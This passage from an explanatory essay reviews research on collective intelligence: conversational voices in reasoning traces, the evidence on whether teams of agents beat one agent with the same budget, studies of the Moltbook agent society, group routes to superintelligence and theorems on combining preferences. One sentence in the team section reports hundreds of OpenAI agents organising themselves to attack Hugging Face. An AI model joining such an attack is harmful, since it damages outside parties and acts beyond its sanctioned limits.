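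The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each reasoning trace: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger.

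Gemini also divided the traces into voices with different personalities and kinds of expertise. In a chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. To test such judgements, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not that it would recognise one person arguing with himself.

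### Does the conversation improve the answers?

To test whether conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Amplifying it raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and increased all four conversational behaviours, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

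This shows that the feature affects accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that conversation does. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its results and backtrack more often. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that some unknown process could separately produce both the conversation and the better answers. Amplifying a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one, so most of the 28-point gain seems to come from something particular to the surprise feature.

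The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicts became more common though neither was directly rewarded. They also trained copies of the model on worked examples first, using dialogues for one copy and monologues about the same problems for the other. After 40 steps of the reward training, the dialogue copy scored about 38 per cent and the monologue copy 28 per cent. According to *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, the two finished almost level, so for this model the dialogues mainly made learning faster. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap lasted, and after 150 steps the dialogue copy scored 40 per cent and the monologue copy about 18 per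 cent.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, later overstated its findings when they wrote that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that the study's statistical model attributes only about 20 per cent of the advantage to the social behaviours, and that such a model can't prove causation. The training experiments support the narrower claim that examples of dialogue can help small models learn some tasks.

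Evidence also suggests that changes of mind in a trace often don't help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million traces for places where a model switched strategies, often after a word such as "wait". These shifts occurred in about 6 per cent of traces. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right 14 per cent of the time when it shifted and 33 per cent when it didn't. Part of the gap arises because models shift more on some problems than on others, but after adjusting for the problem, accuracy was still about 8 points lower in traces with shifts. Yet running the model again with an instruction to reconsider raised accuracy from 32 to 41 per cent.

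These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings. A model may change strategy mostly when its reasoning is already going wrong, so spontaneous shifts would be associated with wrong answers even if reconsidering is useful. A trace can also contain many questions and answers without a change of strategy. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in traces confirm an earlier answer and do little to improve accuracy at the time, but are still useful in training data. This fits the finding that dialogues helped Qwen learn faster.

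### Do the voices have objectives of their own?

Even if the conversation helps, it may not involve separate agents. All the voices in a trace come from the same weights, and training gives one reward for the whole answer. If one voice proposes a mistake and another corrects it, training reinforces both when the final answer is right, so neither is rewarded at the other's expense. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary neural networks, whose parts all serve one objective and so have no separate problems to solve. The voices therefore seem to lack the individualised objectives that Lee and colleagues require of a society, which would make them at most a team.

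One reply is that agents can share weights and still have separate objectives. In Qi and colleagues' modern version of the Hayek machine, every agent uses the same frozen language model. The agents differ in their instructions, bids and wealth, and those that go bankrupt are replaced. On a set of mathematics problems, the market's best run scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for one agent that could attempt whole problems. But the market's average was 43.9 per cent, so the result shows that such a market can work but does not show that it is usually better.

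This answers the objection about shared weights. It also shows that agents can have separate objectives even when the task has a single reward, as long as something divides that reward among them. But DeepSeek-R1 has no separate accounts for its voices, so one that keeps defending a wrong answer does not lose money or disappear while the others continue.

A voice could arguably still have an objective in effect, without a separate reward. When DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting a sentence, one voice kept objecting to words that changed the meaning, as if it aimed to preserve the original meaning. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether traces are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* adds that the model may simply have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful. A better test would be whether a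 voice keeps pursuing its apparent aim when doing so makes the final answer worse. If it drops that aim whenever the shared task requires it, there is little reason to think it has its own objective.

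## Do many AI agents together solve what one cannot?

Separate AI agents are easier to study than the voices inside one reasoning trace, because researchers can give a problem to each agent by itself, give the same problem to the group, and compare the results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, use this comparison to define collective intelligence. A group has it on a problem *x* when

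g > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is how well agent *i* does alone, and g is how well the group does, so the group must beat its best member. This is a stricter condition than a high *c*, which only means that a group did better than other groups. Li and colleagues also require that nobody prescribes how the members interact, but the inequality applies equally to organised teams.

It matters whether "best" means best on each problem or best on average. In the toy example of the specialist and the generalist, the pair always used whichever member was better in the current environment, so it beat both of them overall but only equalled the better one in each environment. In practice, Li and colleagues, like most researchers, compare averages over many questions. A group can pass a test based on averages without solving any problem that was beyond all its members.

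### One agent with the same budget

A group can also beat its best member just by making more attempts. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five copies is right 68 per cent of the time. But one copy that answers five times and keeps its most common answer does equally well, so a fair test gives the single agent the same total computation as the group.

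Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single agent that answered only once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer repeatedly. Against single agents with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. Teams did worse in all eight studies that used such a baseline, but did better in one study with a different kind of baseline.

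In one of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, debate between agents seemed to improve accuracy, but the gain came from the extra attempts. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate lost some of the gain.

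Even five answers may be too few for a fair comparison, because debaters also have to read each other's messages. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and the number of tokens is a common measure of computation. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only the others' messages from the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

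KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. Suppose that five agents debate for two rounds and that questions and answers are equally long, so r is 0.5. The agents write 10 answers and read 20 messages, each of which costs half as much as answering afresh. The debate therefore costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 separate answers.

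Tokens are only one possible budget. A team may use more tokens than a single agent but finish sooner, and no comparison can equalise everything at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that researchers give the single agent at least as much of the chosen resource as the team when they want to show that the team helps, and no more than the team when they want to show that it doesn't.

Computation is also different from information. Suppose three agents each hold a secret digit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the digits add up to an odd number. Knowing one or two of the digits reveals nothing about the answer, so each agent alone can only guess. If all three share their digits, they are always right, and the group passes the best-member test. A single agent that held all three digits would also always be right, so the group's advantage depends on the information being divided. Information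 is often divided in practice. Hospitals, for example, can't freely pool their patients' records.

If all the agents have the same information, on the other hand, they can't add to it by talking to each other. Discussion may still help them think, but it uses computation that could be used in other ways. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team on questions that require several facts in sequence. When both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning, the single agent did as well or better.

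Agents that each hold part of the information may not combine it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an openly available model on a task in which different agents saw different evidence. Debate was more accurate than a set of separate attempts that used less compute, but still less accurate than random guessing among the four possible answers.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

Most of these comparisons use questions with a fixed answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks in which agents use tools and adjust to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and three families of language models, for a total of 260 configurations, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budgets the same. Each team's members worked on the same task, so they shared a goal.

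In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. Members of a *decentralised* team send each other messages. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that coordinates and checks the work, and a *hybrid* team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between members.

| Task | Kind of team | Change relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
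| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so a rise from 20 to 36 per cent of tasks completed would count as +80 per cent. Since a team's members would otherwise work as single agents, a team that improves this much passes the best-member test.

The differences mostly depend on how well a task can be divided. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In the planning game, each step limits what is possible later, so an agent that knows only part of the plan can easily ruin it. The team also has to summarise what it knows in messages, which lose detail and use tokens that a single agent could devote to the problem.

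Checking agents' work also matters. By Kim, Gu and colleagues' measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result.

They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than 45 per cent of the tasks. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how something similar can happen in a discussion. Suppose that in each round, 30 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, while 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, 15 per cent of the group switches to the right answer and 5 per cent switches to a wrong one, so accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one round. If 90 per cent start out right, only 3 per cent of the group switches to the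 right answer and 9 per cent switches to a wrong one, so accuracy falls to 84 per cent. Accuracy stays the same if the share that starts out right is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent.

In general, discussion lowers the agents' average accuracy if it starts above a/(a + b), where a is the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer and b is the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. The break-even point depends on how persuasive right and wrong answers are, so 45 per cent is unlikely to hold for every task. Even very capable models may still benefit from working in teams, since there will be harder problems on which each of them usually fails.

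Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rates the scaling study's budgets as only approximately matched, because the study capped the number of steps the agents could take but not all the resources they used. The study's statistical model is better at choosing between a team and a single agent than at predicting how well either will do. It picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing, but it explains about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

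Many experiments also use agents that were never trained to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that developers often create a team just by giving copies of a model different instructions. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. Large-scale coordination is possible, since in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and divided up the work in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Results from teams of untrained copies may therefore underestimate what trained teams can do, but researchers still need to compare trained teams fairly with a single agent.

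### Two million agents and few replies

A team has a goal to coordinate around. Li and colleagues studied what happens without a common goal on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had over two million members. They introduced agents that looked like ordinary members and posted three kinds of problem, which nobody had asked the other agents to solve.

The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that is difficult even for the best models. Li and colleagues compared the replies with the answers of two models that often power Moltbook's agents.

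| | Correct, all 2,158 questions | Correct, the 35 questions with comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 7 |
| At least one comment on Moltbook | 0.19% | 4 |
| The discussion as a whole | 0.14% | 3 |

The society failed mainly because 98.4 per cent of the questions got no comments. Where there were comments, the discussion as a whole did slightly worse than the best individual comment. Three or four correct answers are too few to show that discussion made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

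Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions contained useful ideas. They removed comments that gave an explicit answer and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The changes were small, ranging from three more questions right to four fewer. GPT-5.2 went from three right to five, but it had got five right without help in the comparison above, so a change of two could easily be chance.

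The second kind of problem needed only simple arithmetic, but Li and colleagues spread the facts over several comments. For example, a post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while comments gave her games per year and points per game. Very few agents tried to combine the facts, but those that did usually succeeded. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply. The other ten attracted 12 attempted solutions, of which 11 were correct.

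The third task was to continue a count. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, and only 6 of those gave the right next number.

These results are good evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that a large number of agents is not enough for collective intelligence. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents *could* solve hard problems together, because an agent on Moltbook had no reason to work on a stranger's exam question. The comparison with single models also fails the equal-budget condition, this time to the group's disadvantage, because the models attempted every question while the society attempted almost none. A fairer test would reward agents for answering and measure whether they began to build on each other's work.

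Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, offer a different explanation for the shallow interaction. They studied 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments on Moltbook and found that 93.5 per cent of posts got no reply. Even the larger discussions mostly consisted of one popular agent and a crowd of commenters who ignored each other. Lu and colleagues also scored how equally the members of a discussion took part, with higher scores for more equal participation. Moltbook scored 0.41, Reddit 0.52, and people meeting face to face at a conference 0.69, so some of the difference between Moltbook and the conference may be typical of online discussion in general.

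Lu and colleagues argue that this structure, not the agents' ability, prevents collective behaviour. To test this, they simulated how a norm spread among agents playing a game in which each player can contribute to a common fund. Each agent had its own payoff, so these agents had no common goal either. They interacted in pairs or in groups of three or five, and the larger groups followed the majority.

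When 5 per cent of agents started with the norm, it spread to about 91 per cent of the population in pairs but to less than 2 per cent in groups of three or five. When 15 per cent started with it, it reached 97 per cent in groups of three. This makes sense if a group changes only when a majority of its members support the norm. About one in 140 randomly formed groups of three contains two or more supporters when support is 5 per cent, compared with about one in 16 when it is 15 per cent.

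So group discussion made the spread of the norm all-or-nothing, but it didn't make the agents better at spreading it. At the lower level of support, simple pairs did far better. Spreading a norm is also a doubtful measure of intelligence, since bad ideas can spread too. Lee and colleagues mention experiments in which populations of AI agents developed strong shared biases although the individual agents were unbiased. Such a bias is a property of the group, but it isn't an improvement in problem-solving.

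Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 22 language models. Their measure of participation hardly varied between models, as expected, since the researchers decided who would talk to whom. But under identical conditions, almost no agents using GLM-5 adopted the norm, while nearly all agents using GPT-5.4 did. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that structure determines which outcomes are possible. The result also shows that the choice of model can decide which of those outcomes occurs, so it is hard to accept their stronger claim that a society is limited by how its members connect and not by how capable they are.

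### Groups as a route to superintelligence

Some researchers expect groups of more capable agents to do much better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses how AI might progress from roughly human-level general intelligence to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed the universal intelligence measure, co-wrote the paper. In one of its four possible routes, many human-level agents form a *group agent*, such as a fully automated company, whose goals and beliefs may differ from those of its members.

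This could happen in two ways. Agents could trade services in a market, with prices guiding each to useful work, as in a much larger version of the Hayek machine. Or a central agent could direct the rest. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people can exchange only a limited amount of information. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, and the employees might be copies of one another with closely matched goals. A market of agents with separate interests would be closer to a society than such a company, which would be a team.

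Genewein and colleagues argue that human groups outperform individuals because groups can work on many things in parallel and their members can specialise. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book available. But AI systems so far seem to benefit mostly from working in parallel. When developers make one copy of a model the programmer and another the reviewer, both usually have the same abilities and differ only in their instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its members could separately.

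That question matters for one of their more optimistic suggestions, that a large group of models might become superintelligent even if each member stayed near human level. They consider that models trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton might never discover quantum mechanics. A large group still seems plausible as a route to superintelligence for work that needs only existing concepts. But if every copy lacks the same concept, it isn't clear how a million copies would find it, unless some of them learned different things by experimenting on the world.

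### Do the gains run out?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly helps finish many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the benefit of each additional agent shrinks quickly. He disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers could improve AI so fast that progress would become self-reinforcing.

The argument depends on the shape of the curve that relates agents to results. Naam distinguishes several:

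- With *linear* returns, twice as many agents produce twice as much.
- With *power-law* returns, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power below 1. If the power is 0.5, doubling the output takes 4 times as many agents. If it is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many.
- With *logarithmic* returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, for example five points on a test.
- With *sub-logarithmic* returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

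He thinks the best evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic or sub-logarithmic returns. If so, going from 100 agents to a billion, seven tenfold increases, might add 35 points to a score. If output instead grew with the square root of the number of agents, the same increase would multiply output by about 3,200.

Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and that he would like more of them. Going from 100 agents to a billion is also a very long extrapolation. Some of the flattening may come from the tests, since scores can't rise above 100 per cent. Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weak evidence about teams, because computing capacity and human attention could also limit the number of experiments.

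Researchers who expect faster progress make different assumptions. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the quality of AI software grows faster than the research effort needed to improve it further. According to Naam, the model behind this view assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that such arguments tend to leave out how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort in parallel. For example, a laboratory with a million AI researchers gains little if most of them are waiting for the same experiment to finish.

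Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that running ten times as many agents in parallel improves performance only about as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. For example, a group of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. But each member used only half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time.

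Ord's figures seem more favourable to groups than Naam's, but the two may be compatible. Ord compares the number of agents with the number of tokens, while Naam compares it with results. By Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in agents is worth a three- to fivefold increase in tokens. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds five points to a score, a tenfold increase in agents therefore adds about 2.4 to 3.5 points, and the score still rises logarithmically with the number of agents. But Ord, who had hoped the returns to additional agents would be lower, draws a different conclusion from Naam and thinks they are high enough to make a self-reinforcing acceleration more likely.

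### What did ten thousand agents add?

The most striking result credited to a large group of agents is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the equations can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They cite OpenAI for the proof, and the figures for the agents and hours also come from OpenAI, so none of this is independent confirmation.

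Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't directly refute Naam. As he points out, the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't measure how much each additional one contributed. But the case reveals a weakness in extrapolating from average scores. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent with 100 agents and about 63 per cent with 10,000. A test of 100 agents would make the problem seem out of reach, although 10,000 would probably solve it.

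Having many agents attempt the same problem separately works only if someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is much easier for a proof than for a new economic policy. It also requires that the agents don't all fail for the same reason. The agents don't cooperate, so one agent trying 10,000 times would have the same chance of success as 10,000 agents trying once each.

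But the single agent would need far longer. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years. If Ord's estimate holds for groups this large, one agent would need 81 to 625 times as many tokens as it uses in 88 hours to match the run, which might take it roughly one to six years. If so, a single agent with the same total computation as the group should do better, as in many of the smaller experiments. This assumes that it could keep track of its work for years, which current models may not be able to do. The group can still solve a problem that one agent can't when the answer is needed within a month, much as the sailors together could fix a ship's position before it was out of date.

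Later results suggest that mathematical progress doesn't always take a hundred years of agents' time. In *AI #189*, thezvi reports that OpenAI released solutions in October to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, among many others, using an average of three hours of "Pro-level" computing per question. This suggests that better models explain much of the difference, though these problems may have been easier, and Pro-level computing may itself combine several parallel attempts.

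Some of OpenAI's mathematics is easier to check than its account of the Navier–Stokes run. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. But verifying a proof doesn't show whether finding it required many agents. To test that, OpenAI would have to repeat the Navier–Stokes run with 100 agents and the same total computation, and again with 10,000 agents that can't message each other.

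## Can a society have one objective function?

Ten thousand agents searching for a proof share a goal, so it is easy to tell whether they succeeded. But some residents of a town want a new road and others want quiet, so the town has no universal intelligence score until somebody decides how to combine their goals.

How we weight people's goals can determine how intelligent their society looks. Suppose policy A is worth 0.9 to one resident of a town and 0.1 to another, while policy B is worth 0.5 to each. If the first resident's value counts for 80 per cent of the total, A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and B scores 0.5. If it counts for 30 per cent, A scores 0.34 and B still scores 0.5. A town that pursues A would look clever under the first weighting and foolish under the second. So it matters whether facts about the residents determine how to combine their goals.

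### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known answer comes from economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from the way people choose between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. His theorem has four assumptions:

1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, the member multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
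2. The society ranks lotteries in the same way, with a utility function of its own.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
4. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the society. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that the society's utility for any outcome x must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

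U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + constant

*Measure of Morality* (2025) gives a version that adds *strong Pareto*, the condition that the society must prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This condition makes all the weights positive.

A small example shows why the formula has to be a sum. A council can build a playground, worth 10 to a parent and 0 to a driver, or a car park, worth 0 to the parent and 10 to the driver. The council values the playground at 6 and the car park at 4. If it tosses a coin to choose, the parent and the driver each expect 5, and so does the council, because it also averages over chances. A third option, a footpath, is worth 5 to each of them for certain, so both are indifferent between it and the coin toss. The council must then be indifferent too, so it has to value the footpath at 5. Other odds determine the values of other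 options in the same way, and all the values equal 0.6 × the parent's utility + 0.4 × the driver's.

The theorem does not explain why the weights should be 0.6 and 0.4. Choices between lotteries reveal utilities only up to an arbitrary scale, so multiplying all the driver's utilities by 100 would not change his choices. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless we can meaningfully compare the sizes of different people's utilities. One can add assumptions to get equal weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) does, but the equality then comes from those assumptions rather than from the theorem.

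The same paper's proof shows that requiring a weighted sum rules out little by itself. If the members' preferences are diverse enough, *any* consistent ranking of lotteries is a weighted sum of their utilities, though some of the weights may be negative. Strong Pareto excludes negative weights, but in a large and varied society this still leaves many possible objective functions, from one that serves almost only one person, such as the mayor, to one that treats everyone alike.

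Some economists also reject the second assumption. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes an enormous debate about the theorem's ethical meaning, to which the economist Peter Diamond contributed an argument about fairness in 1967. Suppose only one kidney is available, and two patients with equal weights would benefit equally from it. For a society that maximises expected utility, giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin are all equally good. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. Anyone who agrees must either give up the second assumption or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

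*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker only slightly violates the Pareto principle, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. So a government that occasionally overrides a unanimous preference by a small margin could still have something like one objective function.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires more agreement than most societies have. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) covers the case where members care about the future to different degrees. Suppose one member values each year half as much as the year before, and another values it 90 per cent as much. If they start with equal weights, the patient member's interests count about 19 times as much as the impatient one's after five years. As the title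 indicates, combining their objectives consistently then requires rewards that depend on the past as well as the present. Legg and Hutter's measure can still score such a society, because the environments it uses may give rewards that depend on everything that has happened so far.

The same paper warns that the theorem fails if members assign their own subjective probabilities, and this problem is harder to repair. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

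If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is more than two thirds, it gives her the whole cake whatever the colour. If her weight is less than one third, it gives the whole cake to Bob. In between, it splits the cake. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving Alice all of it, but it would never give Bob all of it, which the bet requires when the cake is green. Changing the robot's beliefs about the colour would not help, because once it has seen the cake, the colour makes no difference to either utility.

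Economists had already proved more general results. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that if a group combines its members' beliefs separately from their values, it can always respect unanimous preferences only if one member's beliefs prevail. In 1995, Philippe Mongin similarly showed that if members differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, a society that maximises expected utility can respect their unanimous preferences, if at all, only by adopting a single member's preferences.

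Critch and Russell's solution is to let the weights change. The robot starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that this person had given to what the robot has since observed:

new weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to the observations

It also uses each person's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that person. Suppose that Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets the whole cake. If the cake had been green, Bob would have got it, so the robot's choice settles a bet between them on the cake's colour.

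Milder disagreements don't always lead to a bet. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green, a red cake would change Alice's weight to 0.3 and Bob's to 0.2. Giving it all to Alice would score 9 and splitting it would score 10, so the robot would split it. But the weights carry over to the next cake. If Alice and Bob regarded the colours of successive cakes as independent and the second cake were also red, their weights would be 0.18 and 0.08. Giving Alice all of the second cake would then score 5.4 and splitting it 5.2, so she would get all of it.

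If everyone has the same beliefs, every weight shrinks by the same factor, so their ratios never change. Harsanyi's formula is therefore a special case of Critch and Russell's rule. They also prove that a policy is *Pareto-optimal* only if it follows their rule for some starting weights. Pareto-optimal means that no other policy would be better in one person's judgment without being worse in another's.

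In one sense, a society that follows this rule still has a single objective. Critch and Russell show that the robot behaves exactly like one agent who believes a weighted coin toss placed it either in Alice's world, where her beliefs are correct and only her utility matters, or in Bob's. A red cake is then evidence that it is in Alice's world. But it would be strange to credit this agent with the society's intelligence, because it performs best in an imaginary mixture of the two worlds.

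The bet may look worse when judged by its actual outcome. Whatever the colour of the cake, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would have given them 40 between them. They both favoured the bet only because each expected to win, and they can't both be right. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" and doubted that a society had to respect it. Someone who shares his doubts can keep Harsanyi's fixed weights by letting the society overrule agreements that rest on contradictory beliefs. The society will then sometimes refuse something all its members want.

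The better choice probably depends on whether the members can walk away. Two companies won't sign a joint contract if both think another one on offer is better, so shifting weights suit them. Critch had this kind of case in mind, as his main aim was to help rival nations share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. But Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract works only if the side that loses weight still honours it afterwards, and they leave out any control that the owners keep over the system once it is running. Citizens who had lost most of their weight through bad forecasts would still live in the country and would have a strong reason to change the rule.

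### Majorities that contradict themselves

A society could vote instead of comparing utilities. But suppose one voter ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No objective function can describe these majority preferences, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

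Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all these conditions: it works whatever the individual rankings are, it ranks one option above another if everybody does, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way. Harsanyi's sum avoids cycles because it gives each option a numerical total, and numbers always have a consistent order. But somebody first has to put different people's numbers on a common scale, and rankings don't provide one.

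Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

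Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant goes free if the judges vote only on the conclusion, but he is liable if they vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from the results.

List and Pettit proved that this problem, too, is more general. No procedure can meet three conditions and always give the group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any combination of rational individual judgments, gives no member special treatment, and treats all propositions alike, so that the group's judgment on each one depends only on what members think about that one. A group that wants to be rational must therefore relax something:

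- It can rely on its members' views converging. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that majority voting is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is then always in the majority. The three judges can't form such a line.
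- It can give one person or a small committee the authority to decide, as many companies do with their directors.
- It can give some propositions priority, as the court does if it votes only on the premises.
- It can require more than a simple majority and leave some questions open. With three propositions at stake, a threshold of more than two thirds prevents contradictions. But two judges out of three are exactly two thirds, so this court would decide nothing.

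The first two options can give a group coherent views, but they also make it less interesting as a candidate for intelligence of its own. If the group's judgments always match those of the person in the middle, or those of a director, we can explain them by that person's judgments alone. Giving priority to some propositions doesn't tie the group's judgments to one person's in this way.

### A group that disagrees with all its members

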